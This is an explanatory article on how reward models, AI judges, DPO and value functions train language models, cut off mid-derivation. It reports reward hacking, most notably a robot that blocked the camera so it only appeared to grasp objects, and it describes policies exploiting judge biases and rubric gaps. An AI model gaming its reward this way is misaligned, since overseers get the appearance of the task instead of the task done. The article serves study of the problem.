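# Learned evaluators and reward models as training signals for AI systems

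## What does it mean to train an AI system against a learned judgment?

Reinforcement learning methods train an AI system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, receives a numerical score, and changes so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For a chess program, the score can come from the rules of the game, which define a win, draw or loss. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often want results that nobody has written a rule to score, such as a summary that is faithful and easy to read. They commonly have a second trained model judge the first one's work and use its judgments as the score.

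A *learned evaluator* is a trained model whose judgments are used to train another AI system. It may be a *reward model*, which scores finished outputs and is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs, or an *AI judge*, a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs in words or numbers. Either way, the system being trained gets better at producing outputs that the evaluator rates highly. How closely those outputs match what the developers wanted depends on how good the evaluator is and how much the training exploits its mistakes.

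### The basic terms

Suppose a language model must find the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026, which are 49. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The *policy* is the model under training, treated as a rule that gives each possible action a probability, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The *state* $s$ is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and the *action* $a$ is the next token. An *episode* runs from the question to the end of the answer. The *reward* is the number that training maximizes, here 1 if the final answer is 49 and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. In long tasks, designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and training then maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$. For language models, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) sets out, every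 token before the last earns 0 and $\gamma$ is 1, so the return is the reward at the end.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, treats the whole answer as a single action, so one question (the "prompt") and one answer make up a complete episode. The total score is the same as when the answer is divided into smaller actions. The choice matters only when someone wants to score the steps of an answer separately.

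The terms "state", "action" and "episode" fit games more naturally. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The state is the board, an action is a move and an episode is one game, which ends when both players pass. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how the program receives its score of +1 or −1 only at the end of the game. It gets no information about which of its moves deserved the credit.

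The math question has the same difficulty. After each batch of answers, an update to the policy makes the tokens of highly rewarded answers more probable and those of poorly rewarded answers less probable. The reward is the update's only measure of an answer's quality, and a sound derivation and a lucky guess that both end in 49 earn the same reward.

### Where the reward comes from

In Go, the rules that determine the reward also define winning, so the reward can hardly diverge from the goal. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the same method to chess with a program called AlphaZero, which received −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. It started from random play and knew only the rules. After four hours of training, it outperformed Stockfish, the strongest program of the 2016 computer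 championship. A system trained on a fixed reward of this kind can become much more skilled than its designers, because nobody has to judge its moves.

Few tasks outside games come with rules like that. Mathematics and programming come close, since a program can often check the result. A reward from such a fixed check is a *verifiable reward*. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write it as

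$$r_{\text{ver}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y) \equiv a(x)],$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the model's response, $\text{ans}(y)$ the final answer in that response and $a(x)$ the answer in the key. The reward is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way: the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find it and compare it. For code, the check consists of running tests.

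*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the case for such checks. A program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and can't be swayed by flattery, but it requires a task with a checkable result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, adds two further drawbacks. Correct answers may be so rare at first that the policy seldom gets a reward to learn from, and a check usually captures only a narrow part of quality, so if it looks only for a final answer of 49, a page of nonsense ending in 49 gets full marks.

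The line between what can and can't be verified is also less sharp than the formula suggests. A simple program may mark two equal answers as different because they are written differently, so some developers have a language model compare them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a developer's report on an openly released model, describes using rule-based checkers for logic and code, and trained models to check science and mathematics. In a test over 450 training steps, the trained checkers did better than a standard math-checking program by 2.0% on average. These trained checkers are also learned evaluators, though their task is much narrower than deciding whether an answer is good.

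For many tasks there is no $a(x)$. A news article has countless acceptable summaries. In an example from Lambert, someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation might get brisk or gentle advice, and no answer key lists the right one. Research is harder still, because the person who commissions it doesn't know the answer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) counts writing long research reports among the tasks without verifiable rewards. In these cases the reward has to come from a judgment, $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ denotes the parameters of the model that makes it. The judgment can be one overall score, or, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, developers can write a rubric of explicit criteria, have an AI judge assess each one, and combine the results into a number.

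Developers use a learned judgment instead of asking people directly mostly because there are so many responses to score. The training runs of Yin and colleagues were small, with 5,000 prompts each, yet each run went through 60 rounds of 1,024 responses, or about 61,000 in total, in roughly three hours. Human raters can supply the comparisons that a reward model learns from, but they can't score responses at that rate during training.

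The same experiments give some idea of how much a learned reward helps. Yin and colleagues trained the same small base model with the same method, but varied the prompts and the source of the reward. They measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses to open-ended requests with those of a reference system.

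| Training prompts | Source of the reward | MATH500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Competition math | Answer key, checked by rule | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Competition math | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, many subjects | Answer key, checked by a model | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

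When the reward came from an answer key, the quality of open-ended responses rose from a very low base and then stalled. More data of the same sort didn't help. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many web questions, with the same model-based check, reached 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the key with a reward model added 12.7 points on the web questions but only 4.4 on competition math, where responses differ mainly in whether they are right. The learned reward therefore helps mainly on prompts that leave room for better and worse answers.

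The AlpacaEval grader is itself a language model, so a score of 61.2 shows only that a system trained to score well with one learned judge also scores well with another, not that it serves people better. Longer answers and heavier formatting don't explain the gap, which persisted on a second benchmark after a correction for both. In math, the run on chat prompts never used an answer key and still came within a point of the run that did, although the answer-key run did better on the hardest exam problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already encode a good deal about correctness. If so, the usual practice of using answer keys for math and learned judges for conversation is partly a matter of habit.

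### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward through behavior the designers would not want if they understood it. In a case OpenAI described in 2017, a simulated robot was trained to grasp objects using the approval of people who watched it through a camera. It learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

A model can exploit any reward that falls short of the real goal, even a fixed check, since code can pass a set of tests and fail at everything the tests leave out. Learned evaluators are more vulnerable because they are approximations with errors nobody has mapped. *DeepSeek-R1* excluded neural reward models from its reasoning training because it found that large-scale training exploits them. This was possible because answer keys were available. Lambert recounts that a later stage of training brought reward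 models back for general requests. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger AI judges substantially reduced the exploitation of medical and science rubrics but did not eliminate it.

### What "evaluator" can mean

People use "evaluator" to mean several different things, and arguments about learned judges easily go wrong when two people have different meanings in mind.

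The oldest usage comes from chess, where programmers call a function that estimates how good a position is an evaluation function. Stockfish's is a weighted sum of features such as material and king safety. AlphaZero uses a neural network instead. For a position $s$ it outputs $v \approx \mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$, the expected final result $z$ of the game. This is a *value function*, an estimate of the reward still to come. It forecasts success as defined by the rules of chess, and training corrects the forecast against the actual result by reducing the squared error $(z - v)^2$. If the network rates a position at +0.8 and the game ends in a loss, the next update lowers that rating.

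In training, a reward model's score is the final result, with no later outcome, such as checkmate in chess, to contradict it. If the reward model gives a high score to a fluent summary that gets a crucial date wrong, the policy will produce more summaries of that kind. The reward model therefore defines success, whatever its makers hoped it would measure.

A learned reward and a learned forecast of that reward can look identical from the outside. In the runs by Yin and colleagues that used a reward model, two neural networks read the same text and each returned a number. The reward model scored the finished response, and a learned value function estimated that score along the way. A single network can also change roles. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes outcome reward models, which are trained on solutions marked right or wrong and predict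 the probability that a solution is correct. While an answer key is available, that prediction is a forecast that can be corrected against the key. Once developers use it as the reward on questions without a key, it defines success. The network's label doesn't show which role it has, so it is more useful to ask what would happen if the number were wrong and whether anything later in training would correct it.

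"Evaluator" can also refer to a whole procedure that helps a weak judge reach a better verdict than it would reach alone. Such procedures are needed because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, people find it hard to evaluate the complex behavior of systems that surpass them, and a reward model trained on those people's choices has no obvious way to avoid their blind spots. Developers can use the procedure's verdict as the reward or as training data for a reward model. *Amplification* lets the judge call copies of a model on subquestions and build its verdict from their answers. In *debate*, two models argue opposing sides in front of the judge, and the model the judge picks as the winner is rewarded.

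## How are reward models and AI judges built and used in training?

The most common way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model that predicts those choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Most newer methods keep this outline and change one part, such as who makes the choices or what form the judgment takes.

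### Collecting comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the one that showed better behavior. They could also mark the two clips as equally good or decline to compare them. Each choice took three to five seconds on average, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

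The system needed little human feedback because the raters only had to teach the reward model. They judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in a formula.

Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons while the policy trained, and found that this stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Developers of language models often use a fixed batch of comparisons instead. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes two answers to each prompt $x$, a rater picks one, and developers add the prompt, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ to the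 dataset.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers add a final layer that outputs a single number, the score $r_\phi(x, y)$, in place of the probabilities for the next token. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

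$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_1) - r_\phi(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

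$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1 and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will choose A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the rater chooses B, the loss is about 1.31, and the update lowers A's score and raises B's.

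The predicted preference between two answers to a prompt depends only on the difference between their scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.2. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the predicted choices or the best policy. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and an answer that scores higher than an answer to a different prompt isn't necessarily better.

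The Bradley-Terry model also makes assumptions about the raters. If one answer scores far above the other, the model predicts that raters will almost never choose the worse one, but people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of choosing the better answer at 95%. Disagreement between raters is a harder problem. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a diverse group's choices can go in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

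### Training the policy

The policy now trains to get high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Writing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that starting model (the "reference policy"), the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

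The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The reward model was trained on the starting model's answers, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like them. The penalty limits this drift and also keeps the policy from converging on a single high-scoring answer.

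In the example above, suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the starting model writes each half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Three candidate policies compare as follows.

| Probability of answer A | Average score | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 88% | 1.08 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The best policy picks A 88% of the time. This follows from a general solution to the objective:

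$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_\phi(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the score. Here A's factor is $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.4$ times B's, and odds of 7.4 to 1 are 88%. With $\beta = 1$ the policy would pick A 73% of the time, exactly as often as raters are predicted to prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$ it would pick A practically always. The starting odds matter as well. If the starting model wrote A only 10% of the time, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the best policy would still write it only 45% of the time, despite its higher score.

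Developers can't use this solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Instead, they approximate it with reinforcement learning, often using proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score. Answers with a better result than expected become more probable. PPO usually estimates the expected result with a value function. At 88%, A and B both earn 0.92 after the subtraction, so a shift in either direction gains nothing.

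### Folding the reward model into the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the solution above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Any policy can thus be read as the best response to some reward, which Rafailov and colleagues call its implicit reward. The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. For a policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, the part that remains is $\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$. Putting this into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

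$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

In the example, a policy that has moved from 50% to 88% on answer A has an implicit reward of $0.5 \ln(0.88/0.5) \approx 0.28$ for A and about $-0.72$ for B. The gap is again 1, so the predicted preference for A is again 73%, and the loss when the rater chose A is again 0.31.

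Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. In their 2023 experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue. It was also much easier to run, because the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

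However, Zhong and colleagues note that the implicit rewards from DPO and related methods are generally worse than explicitly trained reward models at telling good answers from bad ones.

### Why a separate evaluator can help

DPO trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, so it is puzzling that developers still use separate reward models. A reward model learns from the same comparisons, and its scores for the policy's new answers add no new human judgments. The data processing inequality implies that passing the comparisons through a reward model can only lose information about what people prefer.

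Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF can end at the same policies as DPO, even though RLHF first trains a separate reward model. This holds if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and every stage of training finds its exact optimum. If training includes a penalty for moving away from a starting model, the proof also requires that the policy network can represent the best solution. In real training, however, the two methods give different results.

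To measure the difference, they trained small language models called Pythia to summarize Reddit posts. "Offline" training applied the DPO loss to the human comparisons. "Online" training used the same loss, but on comparisons made by a reward model: the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's favorite and least favorite formed a pair. The reward model had learned from the same human comparisons and began as the same fine-tuned model. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged how often each policy's summary beat one written by a person. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates:

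| Training | 1.4 billion parameters (%) | 2.8 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The online runs did better than the offline runs at both sizes, without any extra human data. Swamy and colleagues then looked for the cause. Offline and online DPO took the same number of steps from the starting model and used the same form of penalty, so neither longer training nor the penalty explains the difference. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online run hardly changed the result, which suggests that the gain doesn't come simply from extra answers making a good policy easier to find. Online training also improved on offline DPO when the comparisons came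 only from the starting model's own answers, which suggests that the gain doesn't depend on reward models benefiting more from varied data.

The separate reward model predicted held-out human choices better than the implicit reward did, and it was also better at picking the best of several new answers. This is odd because both came from the same data and the same starting network.

Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that on many tasks, recognizing a good answer takes a simpler rule than producing one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to learn that a route should reach the exit without crossing a wall, which a few examples could teach. A policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction, so it needs examples covering the whole maze.

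A large neural network could represent either rule, but such networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples. A reward model can therefore learn a good rule from a limited set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then computes a policy that does well by that rule. DPO searches among all policies, including many that aren't optimal for any simple reward. Its implicit reward is also a sum over tokens, and each token's share has to reflect how the rest of the answer is likely to go. This makes the implicit reward closer to a value function than to a reward, and harder to learn.

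On this account, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the smaller model. In the first, summaries were only two words long, so there was almost nothing to plan. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO 23.2%, a much smaller gain than before. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. Judging by that standard requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Online training didn't help, scoring 0.352 against 0.354 for offline DPO. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

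The results fit the prediction, but both tests changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries leave less room for one policy to beat another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model wasn't given the reference, so it was probably a poor judge, which would be of little benefit under any theory. Varying the size of the reward model gives more direct evidence. Reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were about equally good at picking the best of several summaries, while a larger policy wrote clearly better ones. Judging summaries therefore seems to need a smaller network than writing them.

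These results cover one kind of task and models that were small even in 2025. The theory also predicts that the gap will close once there are enough human comparisons to identify the best policy directly, but the gap stayed roughly constant at every dataset size Swamy and colleagues tried. They claim only that their explanation held up better in their tests than the alternatives.

The argument also doesn't show that the simple rule is right. "Longer summaries are better" is very easy to learn from a few comparisons, and if raters happened to favor length, it would predict many of their choices. Training would then steer the policy just as efficiently toward padding. Such an error matters more when a policy trains hard against the evaluator.

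### Replacing the human rater

Human comparisons cost money, and raters can struggle with long or technical answers, so developers began asking language models to make the comparisons. Zhong and colleagues trace this practice, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), to work on "constitutional AI" by Bai and colleagues in 2022. In that work, people wrote a set of principles, and a model used them to criticize answers and to judge which of two was less harmful. The reward model then learned from a mixture of AI judgments about harmlessness and human judgments about helpfulness, and the rest of the pipeline stayed the same.

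A second form leaves out the reward model and has a ready-made language model grade the policy's answers during training, as in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. A reward model can go out of date because it was trained on the starting policy's answers, and the policy keeps changing. A general-purpose judge doesn't depend on those answers, but having a large model read every new answer is slow and expensive.

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) list three biases of AI judges from earlier research: judges can favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it is longer, or because the judge itself wrote it. In training, the policy can learn to exploit each of these biases. When a judge compares two answers, repeating the comparison with their order swapped exposes position bias but not the other two.

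### Judges that reason before grading

A standard reward model reads an answer and outputs a number, with no explanation. A *generative judge* receives the question, one or more answers and grading instructions, then writes a critique followed by a verdict. The verdict might be a choice between two answers, a score from 1 to 5, or a decision about whether an answer is correct. Writing the critique first lets the judge check a calculation or compare two arguments before giving a verdict.

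Xu and colleagues at Salesforce trained a family of such judges, called FARE, on 2.5 million examples. Some examples came from existing human and AI judgments. The researchers made others by putting errors into correct answers, or by having 12 models answer questions with known solutions and checking their answers against those solutions. Each example came with a correct verdict but usually no written critique for the judge to imitate. The judge therefore wrote four evaluations of each example, a program discarded those with the wrong verdict, and the researchers trained the judge on one of the rest. They repeated this with successive batches of new examples.

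This procedure checks only the verdict, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason passes the filter, just as a lucky guess of 49 earned full marks in the earlier math example.

Specialized training improved a judge's score on JudgeBench, a test of choosing between two answers, but general ability mattered more. Training raised the larger FARE model's score from 59.4% to 64.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5, a much stronger general model, scored 84.9%. Random guessing scores 25%.

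Xu and colleagues also chose not to have the judge solve each problem before grading it. A judge that solves the problem first may mark correct answers as errors if its own solution is wrong. It also loses the advantage that Swamy and colleagues describe, because it has to produce an answer, which is harder than grading one.

Standard reinforcement learning uses only the grade at the end of a critique, however long the critique is. If a critique correctly identifies a false date in the second paragraph, the policy still receives only a score, such as 3 out of 5. Wu (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models*, notes that written criticism carries more information than a number but needs further processing before some training methods can use it.

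### Rubrics

When an AI judge grades by a rubric, its decisions on the separate criteria have to be combined into one reward. The simplest formula is a weighted average,

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x, y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Take a question about a drug's side effects. The rubric might give 3 points for naming the most dangerous one, 2 for citing a reliable source and 1 for plain language. An answer that meets the first two criteria but is full of jargon earns 5 out of 6, or 0.83.

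Narrow questions are easier to judge consistently than "how good is this answer?", and developers can see on which criterion the policy lost points. But anything the rubric leaves out doesn't affect the score. In this example, an answer could include an invented side effect and still score 0.83, because no criterion covers false claims. Writing a good rubric has some of the same difficulty as writing a reward by hand, although a judge can apply criteria such as "plain language" that no simple program could check.

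Rubrics can also guide an overall verdict. Xu and colleagues wrote a rubric for each dataset they collected, following the instructions given to the original human raters where these existed. A judge without those instructions may disagree with the raters for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### Combining judges with answer checks

Developers often choose the reward source to suit the task. DeepSeek, for example, used fixed rules for reasoning and reward models for general requests. Learned models can also take over checking answers, as in *Step 3.5 Flash*.

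Xu and colleagues made the same kind of substitution, using a FARE judge instead of a string-matching program to decide whether the policy's answer matched the reference. They report that the trained policy performed 14.1% better in the best case. A gain is plausible because string matching gives no reward for a correct answer in unexpected wording. The judge's task is also much easier than grading an essay, because it is given the correct answer.

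Rewards from different sources don't share a scale. An answer check gives 0 or 1, a rubric gives a fraction, and a reward model gives a number with an arbitrary zero point. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, partly solves this by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each one's reward with the group's average. A constant added to every score for that prompt therefore cancels out. The size of the differences between scores can still vary between sources, and developers have to decide how much of each kind of task to include.

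### One model as both player and referee

A reward model normally stays fixed while the policy improves, so the policy may eventually become too capable for the reward model to judge well. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *URPO* by training one model as both policy and reward model. Their method, Unified Reward & Policy Optimization, uses GRPO to train the model on a mix of three kinds of task.

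On math and coding problems, a fixed check determines the model's reward. On preference data, the model scores several answers to a question and is rewarded for how well its ranking agrees with the known one. Agreement is measured by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If the known ranking is A, B, C and the model ranks them B, A, C, two of the three pairs are right and one is wrong, for a reward of about 0.33. On open-ended requests, the model writes eight answers and then scores them all, and those scores become the rewards. Lu and colleagues left out the open-ended requests for the first 100 training steps so that the model could learn to judge before its scores were used as rewards. They also set the KL penalty to zero to let the model explore more freely, so not all current training uses the penalty.

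The URPO paper compares its method with policies trained by GRPO against a separate judge, either a reward model that outputs one score or a generative judge. All the policies started from Qwen2.5-7B. AlpacaEval is again the test of open-ended responses, and the math column is an average over several problem sets.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Math average |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.6 | 24.7 |
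| Separate reward model | 36.4 | 32.1 |
| Separate generative judge | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| URPO | 44.8 | 35.7 |

According to the GPT-4o grader, training against the simple reward model made open-ended responses worse than no training. URPO did best on both measures. On two other base models, it again led on AlpacaEval, but its math average was slightly higher on one and slightly lower on the other. Training collapsed on an ordinary version of Llama 3.1, so Lu and colleagues had to switch to a version with extra training in reasoning.

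The URPO paper also reports that its model scored higher than the separate generative judge on RewardBench, a test of reward models, with 85.15 against 83.55. The 85.15 comes from a version trained without open-ended requests, which scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval. The paper gives no RewardBench score for the version in the table. Another version, trained without the math and coding problems, beat the separate judge on both tests, with 84.70 on RewardBench and 43.1 on AlpacaEval, but its math average fell to 28.6.

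It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from combining the two roles. In the comparison runs, only the separate judge trained on the preference data, whereas URPO's policy trained on it directly. Learning to rank answers may have improved the policy's reasoning, and a policy trained this way might have done just as well with a separate judge. Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

Without the human preference data, the model scored 62.4 on RewardBench, not far above the untrained model's 57.2, even though it had graded its own answers throughout training. Earlier attempts at self-rewarding had also stalled when a model's judgment didn't improve as fast as its writing. Judging may be easier to learn than producing, but the model in these experiments still needed outside judgments to learn it.

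## How does a value function differ from a reward model?

A reward model scores a finished answer. A value function predicts the score that a policy is likely to get, and it can do so while the answer is still being written. The reward depends only on the prompt and the finished answer, but the predicted value also depends on which policy will finish the answer, so it changes as training changes the policy.

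### Value, action value and advantage

Suppose a policy attempts a certain kind of problem by starting with either step A or step B and then writing the rest of the solution. It earns a reward of 1 if the result is right and 0 otherwise. It currently picks each first step half the time, and it succeeds 80% of the time after A and 30% of the time after B.

The *value* of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state onward if the policy $\pi$ makes all the remaining choices. At the start of the problem it is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$. The *action value*, $Q^\pi(s, a)$, is the expected return if the policy takes action $a$ now and then carries on as usual, so it is 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

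$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Step A has an advantage of +0.25 and step B has an advantage of −0.25. As Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, a training update should make better-than-average actions more probable and worse-than-average ones less probable. The sign of the advantage shows whether an action is better or worse than average.

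Now suppose training improves how the policy continues after B, until it succeeds 90% of the time from there. If the policy still picks A and B half the time each, the value at the start rises to 0.85. A's advantage becomes −0.05 and B's becomes +0.05. B is now the better first step, although the reward is still 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one.

This dependence on the policy makes values hard to estimate without training on the policy's results. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, asked GPT-5 to read partial solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model and estimate that model's chance of success. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt included the smaller model's size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter value model trained on the policy's results reached 0.051. GPT-5 could presumably follow the mathematics, but it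 had little information about how often this policy would go wrong later in a solution.

### The Bellman equation

The values of successive states have to fit together. The Bellman equation states how:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s, a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big],$$

where the policy chooses $a$ and $s'$ is the state that follows. The value of a state is the average reward for the next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. In the example the first step earns nothing by itself and $\gamma$ is 1, so 0.55 has to be the average of 0.8 and 0.3.

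The equation holds for a policy's exact values. A neural network's estimates satisfy it only roughly, and the mismatch at each step is the temporal-difference (TD) residual:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the estimate rises from 0.55 to 0.8 after a step, the residual is +0.25. When the estimates are exact, the average residual for an action equals that action's advantage.

### Monte Carlo and bootstrapped estimates

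Computing an exact advantage for a language model would require averaging over every way it could finish its answer, so training programs estimate advantages from samples.

A *Monte Carlo* estimate subtracts the value from the actual return, which is known only when the episode ends. An attempt that starts with A gives $1 - 0.55 = +0.45$ if it succeeds and $0 - 0.55 = -0.55$ if it fails. The average is $0.8 \times 0.45 - 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.25$, which is correct, but one attempt in five gives an estimate with the wrong sign.

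A *bootstrapped* estimate uses the TD residual, which relies on the forecast for the next state. It gives $0.8 - 0.55 = +0.25$ every time, but its accuracy depends on the forecasts.

Schulman and colleagues' method, generalized advantage estimation, mixes the two:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the first residual, which is pure bootstrapping. With $\lambda = 1$, the forecasts for all later states cancel out, leaving the Monte Carlo estimate. Values in between give a less noisy estimate than Monte Carlo, but one that depends partly on those forecasts.

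An *actor-critic* method trains the policy (the "actor") and a value network (the "critic") side by side. The policy makes a batch of attempts, the reward source scores them, and the program uses the critic to estimate an advantage for each action. It then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. It also moves the critic's forecasts toward the returns that the attempts earned, usually by reducing the squared error. PPO is an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy's probabilities can move in one update.

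### What happens when each one is wrong

In a Monte Carlo estimate, the critic only supplies a *baseline*, a number to subtract from the return. Suppose that number is some arbitrary $b$ instead of 0.55. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing A, and let one parameter $\theta$ control it through $p = \sigma(\theta)$. An attempt with return $G$ then changes $\theta$ in proportion to $(1-p)(G - b)$ if it started with A and $-p(G - b)$ if it started with B. On average the update is

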